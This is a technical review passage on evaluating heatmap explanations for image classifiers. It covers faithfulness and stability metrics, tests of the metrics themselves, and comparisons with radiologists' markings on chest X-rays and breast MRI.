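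| Method | LATEC, relative output stability (of 17) | LATEC, max-sensitivity (of 17) | Nishankar and colleagues, max-sensitivity (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 7 | 8.3 |
| Gradient | 3 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Occlusion | 7 | 14 | 6.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 10 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Input×Gradient | 14 | 4 | 7.5 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 9.9 |

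The choice of metric partly explains the difference. The newer study used only max-sensitivity, on which Expected Gradients ranks seventh even in LATEC. Expected Gradients leads in LATEC mainly because of the three relative stability metrics.

But the two studies also disagree on max-sensitivity itself, with a correlation of −0.12 between their rankings of these eight methods. Differences in scaling may be the reason. In LATEC, the five methods with the most concentrated maps are all among the six most stable on max-sensitivity. A map with few bright pixels has a small overall magnitude, so it can change only a little and looks stable unless the metric divides by that magnitude. The newer study's values are mostly around 1 or lower, which suggests that its software did divide by it, since two unrelated maps of 50,176 pixels would otherwise be much further apart.

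The maps probably differ as well. In LATEC, Expected Gradients produces much less concentrated maps than Integrated Gradients, but in the newer study both have a sparseness of 0.616 on ResNet-50. LATEC averages over 40 random samples, and using fewer would make the maps noisier. Nishankar and colleagues do not list GradientSHAP among the methods for which they fixed the random seed. If it drew new random samples for each map, that randomness would count as instability.

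### Stable maps of the wrong region

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that a method can be very stable on a network and still no more faithful than chance. They trained four networks to sort semiconductor wafers into nine classes by the pattern of faulty chips. They expected a method to be more faithful if it reads the same internal quantities that the network uses to reach its output. They therefore used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, which has a class token, and Grad-CAM for the networks that end in a spatial grid. These are the averages for 594 images per network, except that the random order comes from a single training run:

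| Network and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Deletion, random order | Insertion (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.834 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.891 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.893 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.845 |

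Stability here is the cosine similarity between the original map and maps of slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies. The DenseNet maps were among the most stable, with a median of about 0.99, but removing pixels in the order the maps ranked them worked no better than removing them at random. The example maps for ResNet-18 suggest how this can happen. They had nearly the same bright blob in the upper left corner in all nine classes, and a map that doesn't depend on the wafer would change little when the wafer image changes. As Jia and colleagues point out, a map that follows the defect has to move when the defect moves, so this test can penalize accurate maps.

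The comparison puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage because the images are only 64 pixels wide. Swin-Tiny reduces them to a 2 by 2 grid, as standard versions of the two convolutional networks also would, so Grad-CAM could do little more than highlight a quarter of the wafer. Rollout used 16 by 16 patches. Resolution doesn't explain everything, though, since Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.492 on deletion, about the same as deleting in random order. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining the layers also helped rollout.

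RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, better than any other method. This suggests the differences in the table come mainly from the explanation methods, not from what the networks learned. However, RISE has its usual advantage on the deletion test because it also computes its maps from masked images.

Rollout's lead depended on how the removed pixels were filled. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, Rollout's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 in the one training run they compared, and ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM came first with 0.559. They consider zero the more natural fill for wafers because it represents the background, and they suggest that blurring leaves part of a compact defect visible.

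The order also changed on MVTec AD, where the networks had to detect defects in product photographs. With pretrained networks and a single seed, ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, 0.413, and rollout had the worst of the four, 0.770. Yet rollout's maps overlapped most with the marked defects. On ImageNet-S, Nishankar and colleagues found that rollout was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090. But its Pointing Game score was 0.64, close to chance, and its single-deletion correlation was the lowest of all 13 methods.

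## Testing the metrics themselves

In several of these comparisons, the metrics contradicted one another or barely distinguished the methods, so researchers have begun to test the metrics too. They can't check a metric against correct scores, because nobody knows how faithful each heatmap is, but they can check whether it behaves as a sound metric should. A sound metric should give about the same score when someone repeats the measurement and usually rank the methods in the same order from one image to the next. It should also agree with other metrics of the same property and give a bad score to a map that has nothing to do with the network.

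A metric can be consistent without measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, one that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would give the same order on every image. Psychologists who design tests call consistency "reliability" and use "validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

### How much the ranking varies between images

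Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychological testing. In their analogy, the network is the person being tested, each attribution method is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the metric is the marking scheme. They checked AOPC in both orders of removal and single-deletion correlation, which they estimated from 100 randomly chosen pixels. For this they used four attribution methods, an edge detector and their CIFAR-10 network, which classified 86% of the test images correctly.

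To measure how far the images agree about the methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings from different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. With many images and no ties, alpha is practically the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images.

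| Metric | Mean colour as fill | Random colours as fill | Mean colour, edge detector included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, 20 most important pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| AOPC, 100 most important pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| AOPC, 100 least important pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Single-deletion correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Even that value is partly due to the edge detector, which tends to rank last on most images and so makes the rankings look more alike.

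A low alpha matters most to someone who wants to know which method to trust on one particular image. It matters less for an average over many images. If rankings from single images have an average correlation of $\alpha$, then average rankings from two separate sets of $m$ images have an expected correlation of about

$$\frac{m\alpha}{1+(m-1)\alpha}.$$

For 50 images, the number LATEC scored per dataset, this gives 0.97 if alpha is 0.37, but only 0.68 if alpha is 0.04. With all 10,000 test images, both values exceed 0.99. The average rankings of Tomsett and colleagues are therefore quite repeatable for this network, but they poorly predict the ranking on a single new image.

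The other two checks use correlations across images. One measures whether different methods tend to score well on the same images. Excluding the edge detector, the average correlation between methods was between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the settings, for AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for single-deletion correlation.

The higher values may have more to do with the images than with the maps, since some images lose their class score quickly no matter which pixels are removed. The final check, which compares two metrics on the same maps, supports this. AOPC scores from the two orders of removal had a positive correlation for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A large fall in the class score is good when the most important pixels go first and bad when the least important do. If these are raw scores, as they seem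 to be, a map tended to look good in one order on the same images where it looked bad in the other. Frogs fit this pattern, with better scores than other classes in the first order and worse scores in the second.

Scores from single-deletion correlation and AOPC had a correlation of at most 0.34, and for DeepSHAP it was zero. Versions of AOPC that differed only in fill colour had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues note that one small network cannot prove metrics unreliable in general. They recommend that anyone using a metric run these checks on their own data and model.

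### Minor and disruptive changes

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a software framework that tests metrics by adding noise to the image or to the network's weights and checking whether the predicted class changes. A metric's scores should stay about the same after a minor change, which leaves the class as it was, and should change after a disruptive one, which alters the class. For images, the suggested settings add values between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor change and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one.

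The framework makes four measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- After minor changes, it compares the old and new scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired values have shifted. It records the average p-value, which is high if the scores look alike.
- After disruptive changes, it runs the same test and records 1 minus the average p-value.
- It counts how often a method keeps its rank on an image after minor changes.
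- It counts how often a map's score gets worse after disruptive changes.

The final result, called meta-consistency, is the average of the four. The table gives results for four metrics on ImageNet, averaged over the tests with changed images and changed weights. The last two rows, which are not from the study, show what the formulas would give for a metric that returned random numbers and for one that gave every map the same score.

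| Metric | Scores alike after minor change | Scores differ after disruption | Ranks kept after minor change | Scores worse after disruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Pointing Game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
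| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| One constant score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Faithfulness Correlation ranks explanation methods almost at random. When the ImageNet experiment added noise too weak to change the prediction, a method kept its rank 34% of the time, and with three methods it would do so a third of the time by chance. This fits the null result that Nishankar and colleagues got from the same metric on eight backbones. Pixel flipping did much better and had the highest average of the ten metrics tested, just ahead of the model randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues.

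The averages need careful interpretation, however. When scores vary slightly with no trend, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. An excellent metric would therefore get about 0.5 on the first measurement and about 0.88 overall. Hedström and colleagues point out that no metric reached 1, but a metric could hardly do so unless minor changes had no effect at all on its scores. P-values also depend on the number of images, because even a tiny shift becomes significant in a large enough sample.

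I think the harder question is whether scores ought to get worse after disruption.

A network with scrambled weights still depends on some parts of the image, so a faithful map of that network should score well. In one of the two tests, Max-sensitivity scores changed after every disruption but got worse for only 2% of the maps, which means the disrupted network's maps were nearly always steadier. This result reflects the network and its maps, not a fault in the metric. The Pointing Game's figure is low for a different reason. The metric records only a hit or a miss, so many scores cannot get worse even if the map changes a good deal.

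Another possible reason for pixel flipping's strong reaction is that the test keeps tracking the original class, which the disrupted network no longer predicts. The probability of that class is therefore low before the test removes any pixels, so the area under the curve changes whatever the map looks like.

### Meaningless maps as a test

A more direct check is to include maps that explain nothing and see where a metric ranks them. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added three dummy methods to nine real ones: a random map, an edge detector and a fixed bright blob in the centre. They scored all 12 with 14 metrics on 2,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using another ResNet-50.

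No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies badly on every network and dataset. On ResNet-50, pixel flipping and Selectivity, a removal test that takes out square patches, both gave the random map a good rank. Nieradzik and colleagues had seen a similar failure with deletion. The central blob came first or last on monotonicity, depending on the dataset. This version of monotonicity adds pixels from least to most important and counts the steps on which the class probability rises. On VGG-16, the average ranks were so similar that the metrics hardly separated the methods.

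A random map should never score well on faithfulness, so a metric that gives one a high score has failed more seriously than a metric that does the same for a central blob. The blob is a better guess, since removing the middle of a photograph often removes the object.

The dummies did well on some of the other metrics too, mostly for the reasons that earlier sections gave:

| Property | Random map | Edge detector | Central blob |
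|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Poor on max-sensitivity | Poor on max-sensitivity, among the best on the Lipschitz estimate | Best on max-sensitivity |
| Sensitivity to the weights | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Low complexity | No clear expectation | No clear expectation | Poor |

Stassin and colleagues treat the edge detector's good Lipschitz score as a flaw in the metric and recommend max-sensitivity instead. But a simple filter's output changes only in proportion to changes in the image, so an edge map is fairly stable and may deserve its good score.

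They also measured how far the metrics agree, using Kendall's $\tau$. Twelve maps make 66 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.97 means that two metrics order only one pair differently. With ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, $\tau$ was 0.97 and 1.0 for sparseness and complexity, and 0.91 and 1.0 for max-sensitivity and its average-case version. Reporting both metrics when they agree this closely adds almost nothing. Among the faithfulness metrics, no two were significantly correlated on all three combinations of network and dataset. Faithfulness Correlation and single-deletion correlation came closest, with 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet.

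The fill value also had a large effect on some metrics. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues replaced pixels with black, white or two kinds of random values and compared the resulting rankings. For Selectivity, $\tau$ stayed above 0.85 between any two fills. For pixel flipping and monotonicity, it sometimes fell below 0.2, so changing the fill reversed the order of at least 40% of the pairs. Selectivity is probably steadier because it removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Hesse and colleagues, who removed larger squares, also found that the fill hardly mattered.

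All of this lets researchers choose settings that suit the method they favour, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) argue about metrics with many settings in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. Without a correct answer, there is no best setting to find, so researchers usually copy their settings from similar studies.

### A map trained to win

If a metric measures faithfulness, then the map with the best possible score should be the most faithful one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, put this to use with a method called Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce high-scoring maps. Schinagl and colleagues had the same aim but used a smooth approximation to sorting. Ra-NEM relies on the fact that the insertion area is an average over $k$ of the class probability when only the top $k$ pixels are visible. Its training repeats these steps:

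1. The second network reads the classifier's internal features and produces a heatmap.
2. The algorithm picks a random $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. A little randomness in the scores lets it try different selections.
3. The classifier, which stays fixed, computes the probability of the class it originally predicted. Training adjusts the second network to raise that probability.

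Choosing $k$ uniformly at random means each step improves the insertion area on average. Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others. They scored each map by its insertion area, starting from a blurred image, minus its deletion area, with deleted pixels set to zero, so higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
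| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks but only fifth of nine on VGG16, so the training did not find the best possible map there. On ResNet-50 its lead over RISE was small. In five further training runs it scored between 0.581 and 0.602. However, after 12 to 16 minutes of training for each network, Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

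The study compares Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 on ResNet-50 with the scores of gradient methods, with and without a noise filter called FORgrad. This comparison needs correcting because the unfiltered scores match the averages over four networks, not the ResNet-50 values. If the filtered scores are also averages, Integrated Gradients' filtered score of 0.407 should be compared with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494.

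#### Changing the fill

On ConvNeXt, Møller and colleagues repeated the measurement with the same fill for both curves:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The order is the same in every column, and the paper concludes that the ranking appears stable. But Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with a zero fill to 0.063 with a blur fill. RISE also beats Integrated Gradients in all three columns, but Integrated Gradients is ahead on the same network in the main measurement, which combines a blur with zeros (0.332 to 0.253). Testing three methods on one network is not enough to show that the fill doesn't matter.

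#### Whether winning makes a better explanation

Ra-NEM's maps capture something beyond the exact quantity used in training, because they also did well on a deletion task. Ra-NEM's training always keeps the top pixels and never removes them first, so it does not directly optimize the usual deletion test. The study's theory treats the insertion and deletion curves as equivalent if they share a fill, but its deletion formula removes the *least* important pixels first. With the usual order, insertion and deletion can have different winners, as the four-patch example showed. On the deletion task, removing 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.

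Ra-NEM's other good results are less informative. It had the best average stability, but a trained network that produces smooth maps would be stable in any case. It also passed the weight-randomization test, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between maps from before and after randomization. But the second network had learned to use the trained classifier's features, so random features would be unfamiliar input and would change its output, even if the new map did not describe the random classifier.

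The greatest danger is that the second network learns to draw shapes that suggest the class, since training rewards any selection of pixels that makes the classifier confident. Petsiuk and colleagues' oval "balloon" appeared by accident, but a trained network could learn to produce such shapes. In one example from Møller and colleagues, the map for a hammer marks the shaft and the outline of the head, and they infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. That may be correct, but the map would look the same if a hammer-shaped outline on a plain background were enough to produce the answer "hammer". Applying the same selection to an unrelated photograph would help distinguish these explanations. If the probability of "hammer" rose there too, the classifier would be responding partly to the shape of the selection.

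So a high score shows that Ra-NEM is good at finding pixels that are enough for a prediction under particular fills. For someone who wants exactly that, it is a better choice than a method that finds them by luck. For other purposes, a trained map may be most useful as a reference for judging other methods. If it scores 0.468 on ConvNeXt, then RISE's 0.253 is far from the best attainable score, which we could not learn by ranking existing methods.

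### One question or several

Most of this work treats disagreement between metrics as a sign that some of them measure badly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of it has another source. "Accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement, and each metric completes it differently. They write a metric's score for an explanation $e$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

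where $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original, $\ell$ judges the network's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the judgements. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of the eight show how the choices differ:

| Metric | Comparisons | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Replace the top-ranked regions, in growing numbers | Fall in the class score | Average |
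| Insertion | Restore the top-ranked pixels, in growing numbers | Class score that remains | Average |
| Infidelity | Subtract random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and measured fall | Average |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Replace random sets of one size | Predicted fall paired with measured fall | Correlation |

An example from their appendix shows that these choices matter even without any noise. A network has four inputs and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three maps then compete, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only each map's top two inputs:

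| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first map perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but its top two inputs are nearly useless by themselves. More data would not change these figures, because every value is exact.

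Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why metrics disagree. People might have conflicting ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but make it precise in different ways, or they might agree on a precise quantity and measure it with error. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second explanation because a heatmap doesn't specify what its scores mean. A reader can take them as predicted drops, as an order of importance, or only as a selection of the brightest patches, and the same map can be right on one reading and wrong on another.

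Their case study of how a map's purpose can settle the choice of method concerns US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method splits the 4 evenly, so each factor gets 2 and a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. If the purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records, that counts against the Shapley ranking. But removing factors one at a time would miss redundant ones, as in the four-patch example, so the purpose narrows the choice here without completing it.

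A weakness of the argument is that its formula covers only metrics that evaluate a fixed network by its outputs on altered inputs. This excludes ROAR and any metric based on the network's internal computation. Unsurprisingly, the eight metrics share one idea of accuracy. People who think a faithful map must follow the internal computation may have a different idea, which this set of metrics could not reveal. Shanklin and colleagues also concede that some choices, including what replaces a removed feature, could count as part of either the question or the measurement.

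### Evidence that would separate the two views

Averaging many metrics should bring a ranking closer to the truth if they are noisy measurements of one quantity, but not if they measure different properties, because the average then measures none of them. LATEC found that faithfulness metrics agree only slightly more than random rankings would. That result fits either view, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

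Random error is the easiest part to isolate. A researcher can rank the methods on two halves of the images and see how well each metric agrees with itself. If $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are these self-agreements and $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between two metrics, the correlation without random error would be about

$$\frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}}.$$

If two metrics have a correlation of 0.3 and each has a reliability of only 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.75 and noise explains most of the disagreement. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.33 and the disagreement is real. The disagreement in the data from Tomsett and colleagues is also real, at least between the two orders of removal. Those orders gave nearly opposite rankings, even though using 10,000 images left very little uncertainty in each average.

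Systematic error is harder to rule out, because a bad fill distorts every image in a similar way and adding more images doesn't remove the error. One test is to repair the suspected fault and see whether the metrics converge. When Rong and colleagues filled removed pixels using neighbouring ones, the two removal orders agreed much better. If the aim is to explain how the network treats intact photographs, a large part of the earlier disagreement was therefore measurement error. The remaining gap could come from a fill that is still imperfect or from a real difference between what the two orders measure.

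A network that simply adds up evidence from separate patches would distinguish these possibilities better, because all the metrics should agree on its best map. If they disagreed, that would point to a measurement problem in the fill, the sampling or the settings. An experimenter could then add redundant patches step by step. Disagreement that grew with the redundancy would support Shanklin and colleagues.

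## Comparison with expert markings and with what helps people

Doctors tend to judge a heatmap by whether it marks what they would have marked. An expert's marking shows where the disease is, which no test on the network can show, but not which parts of the image the network used. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the chest around a lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, so a network can learn to recognize the tube instead of the lung. Much of the tube lies outside the area a radiologist would outline, so a heatmap that accurately showed what the network used would overlap poorly with the outline.

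Overlap with expert markings is still the right measure when clinical researchers use heatmaps to locate disease, because the maps work for this only if they highlight the diseased area. Outlining disease by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a network only to classify whole images and then use heatmaps to find the disease.

### Overlap with radiologists' markings

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with exact outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. They measured overlap as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. The curve plots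 one against the other as the brightness threshold for highlighting varies. A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random values scores roughly the fraction of the image that the marking covers.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best heatmap) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the training markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad (worst heatmap) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

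XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image. It was the only method that clearly beat a map made by averaging the training markings, which uses neither the network nor the X-ray under test. A map can evidently get a fair overlap score by marking where the disease usually is. XRAI's overlap scores also varied widely, and on pneumothorax their standard deviation of 0.240 was larger than their average. Arun and colleagues recommend networks trained on the markings when the aim is to locate disease.

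In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again. The agreement between the two groups shows how well a heatmap could reasonably be expected to do. Saporta and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and four more methods on DenseNet-121 only. Each test used a combination of 30 trained networks.

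Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best but fell short of the radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the study, Grad-CAM's overlap score (intersection over union) was 26.6% lower on average, and its hit rate on the Pointing Game was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Small, elongated or irregular findings were hardest to locate. For tubes, wires and other devices, the network's classification score was 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

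Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid reduces its overlap with expert markings. The grid had 14 by 14 cells for X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 143 by 143 pixels. If a map marked exactly one cell, and a round lesion 100 pixels across lay inside it, the intersection over union would be only 0.38.

The coarse maps still overlapped with the expert outlines better than the second group of radiologists did for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, the overlap was 56.1% higher. This is probably due more to inconsistency in how radiologists draw outlines than to Grad-CAM's accuracy. The radiologists' overlap was only 0.720 even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, and Grad-CAM did not significantly beat them on hit rate for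 any finding.

A network's confidence also correlated with overlap (0.285 over all findings), and Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network is confident. Part of this correlation may result from the study's method. The analysis included findings that the network missed, and because the study took its heatmap outlines from the network's own predictions, a missed finding would have no outline and therefore no overlap.

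These figures cannot show whether the networks or the heatmaps were at fault. Saporta and colleagues call rejecting a sound network because of a bad map the "nightmare scenario". When several methods are compared on one network, any difference in overlap must come from the methods. But the method with the most overlap may still be less faithful to the network than another.

The overlap between heatmaps and people's markings can vary greatly with the network. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* (2024) compared four people's markings on scans of bodies with heatmaps from networks diagnosing drowning. The median intersection over union was 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for InResV2. InResV2's maps covered the whole marked area, but about 86% of the highlighted area lay outside it, so its low score may reflect coarse maps more than different reasoning.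 The overlap also varied with who made the markings. AlexNet's median was 0.42 against one person's markings and 0.52 against another's.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Arun and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps stay similar after retraining. For repeatability, they trained InceptionV3 twice from different random starting points and compared the two heatmaps for each X-ray. For reproducibility, they compared heatmaps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. Both comparisons used SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps.

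| Map | Pneumothorax, retrained | Pneumothorax, other architecture | Pneumonia, retrained | Pneumonia, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.176 | – | 0.270 | 0.184 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.976 | – | 0.802 | – |

XRAI was the most consistent method in all four comparisons. Its consistency may have little to do with the networks, because XRAI divides the image into regions before scoring them, and the same X-ray has the same regions whichever network is being explained. SmoothGrad may be more consistent than its score suggests, since noise lowers SSIM. The 0.976 for pneumothorax is probably inflated, because a network trained to outline a small area leaves most of the image blank, and two blank areas count as identical.

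Low repeatability is also not necessarily a fault. If one trained copy of a network relies on the chest tube and another on the edge of the lung, faithful maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match. An experimenter could test for this by removing the patches that the first network's map ranks highest and running both networks on the altered image. If only the first network's score fell, the difference between the maps would reflect a real difference between the networks.

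Arun and colleagues then randomized InceptionV3's weights. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomization were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, contrary to its best-known result, from 2018, while Integrated Gradients and XRAI failed on both. The threshold may explain the reversal, because a noisy method's maps of two X-rays already differ so much that randomization has little room to make its maps less alike. XRAI's failure was also not complete, since its maps' overlap with the disease fell significantly when the weights were randomized.

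A shorter preprint by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation instead of SSIM on the same pneumonia data. By that measure, Grad-CAM rather than XRAI gave the most similar maps across the two architectures. These studies and Saporta and colleagues' benchmark are several years old and cover only convolutional networks, so their rankings are little evidence of how the methods would rank on transformers. The problems with interpreting overlap and agreement apply to any architecture.

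### Breast scans and the choice of removal test

A heatmap can mark a lesion convincingly without being faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) examined this with a vision transformer that classifies three-dimensional breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. In the paper's malignant example, every class-specific method marked the lesion, but the methods' scores on removal tests differed substantially.

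The comparison covered seven methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention with the gradient of a class score. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions.

They first varied what happens to a removed patch. They painted it black or white, using values outside the range of the test scans, or gave it the lowest brightness in the scan. In a fourth version, attention masking, they left the pixels alone and excluded the patch from the attention calculation, so that no other patch could receive information from it. These are deletion areas, for which lower is better:

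| Map | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best map beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. The three class probabilities add up to 1, so a network that gave the same output for every damaged scan would average about 0.33 over the three classes, whatever the order of removal. All the scores in the black column are close to 0.33, which suggests that a few black patches may be enough to make the network stop responding to the rest of the scan.

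In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every fill, and the gap between them was never more than 0.010, well within the uncertainty. The fill mainly changed whether the test separated good maps from random ones. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The results for GMAR don't help settle how much the ranking changes, because its attention-masking score is 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. The higher score would put it behind HiResCAM, which it beats with the other three fills.

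The other choice they tested, averaging each class-specific method's maps over all three classes, had a larger effect. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because a map for "malignant" contains information about the class that attention rollout cannot have. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and Grad-CAM dropped from joint first to last among the methods, although it still beat a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout's area rose to 0.409, about level with ordinary attention rollout (0.413) and last-layer attention (0.407).

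Poolpol and colleagues infer that class-specific methods do better partly because they use class information. That is plausible, but the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, which may have hurt Grad-CAM's performance separately. Removing class information also makes the comparison fairer only for questions that don't involve a particular class. If a doctor wants to know why the network chose "malignant" over "benign", that information is part of the answer.

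Stopping early made less difference. Over the first 30% of patches removed, Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 to 0.117, where lower is better), while Grad-CAM scored slightly better on insertion (0.637 to 0.621, where higher is better). Poolpol and colleagues say that patch size and whether to track the predicted or the labelled class can also affect the result, but they did not vary either.

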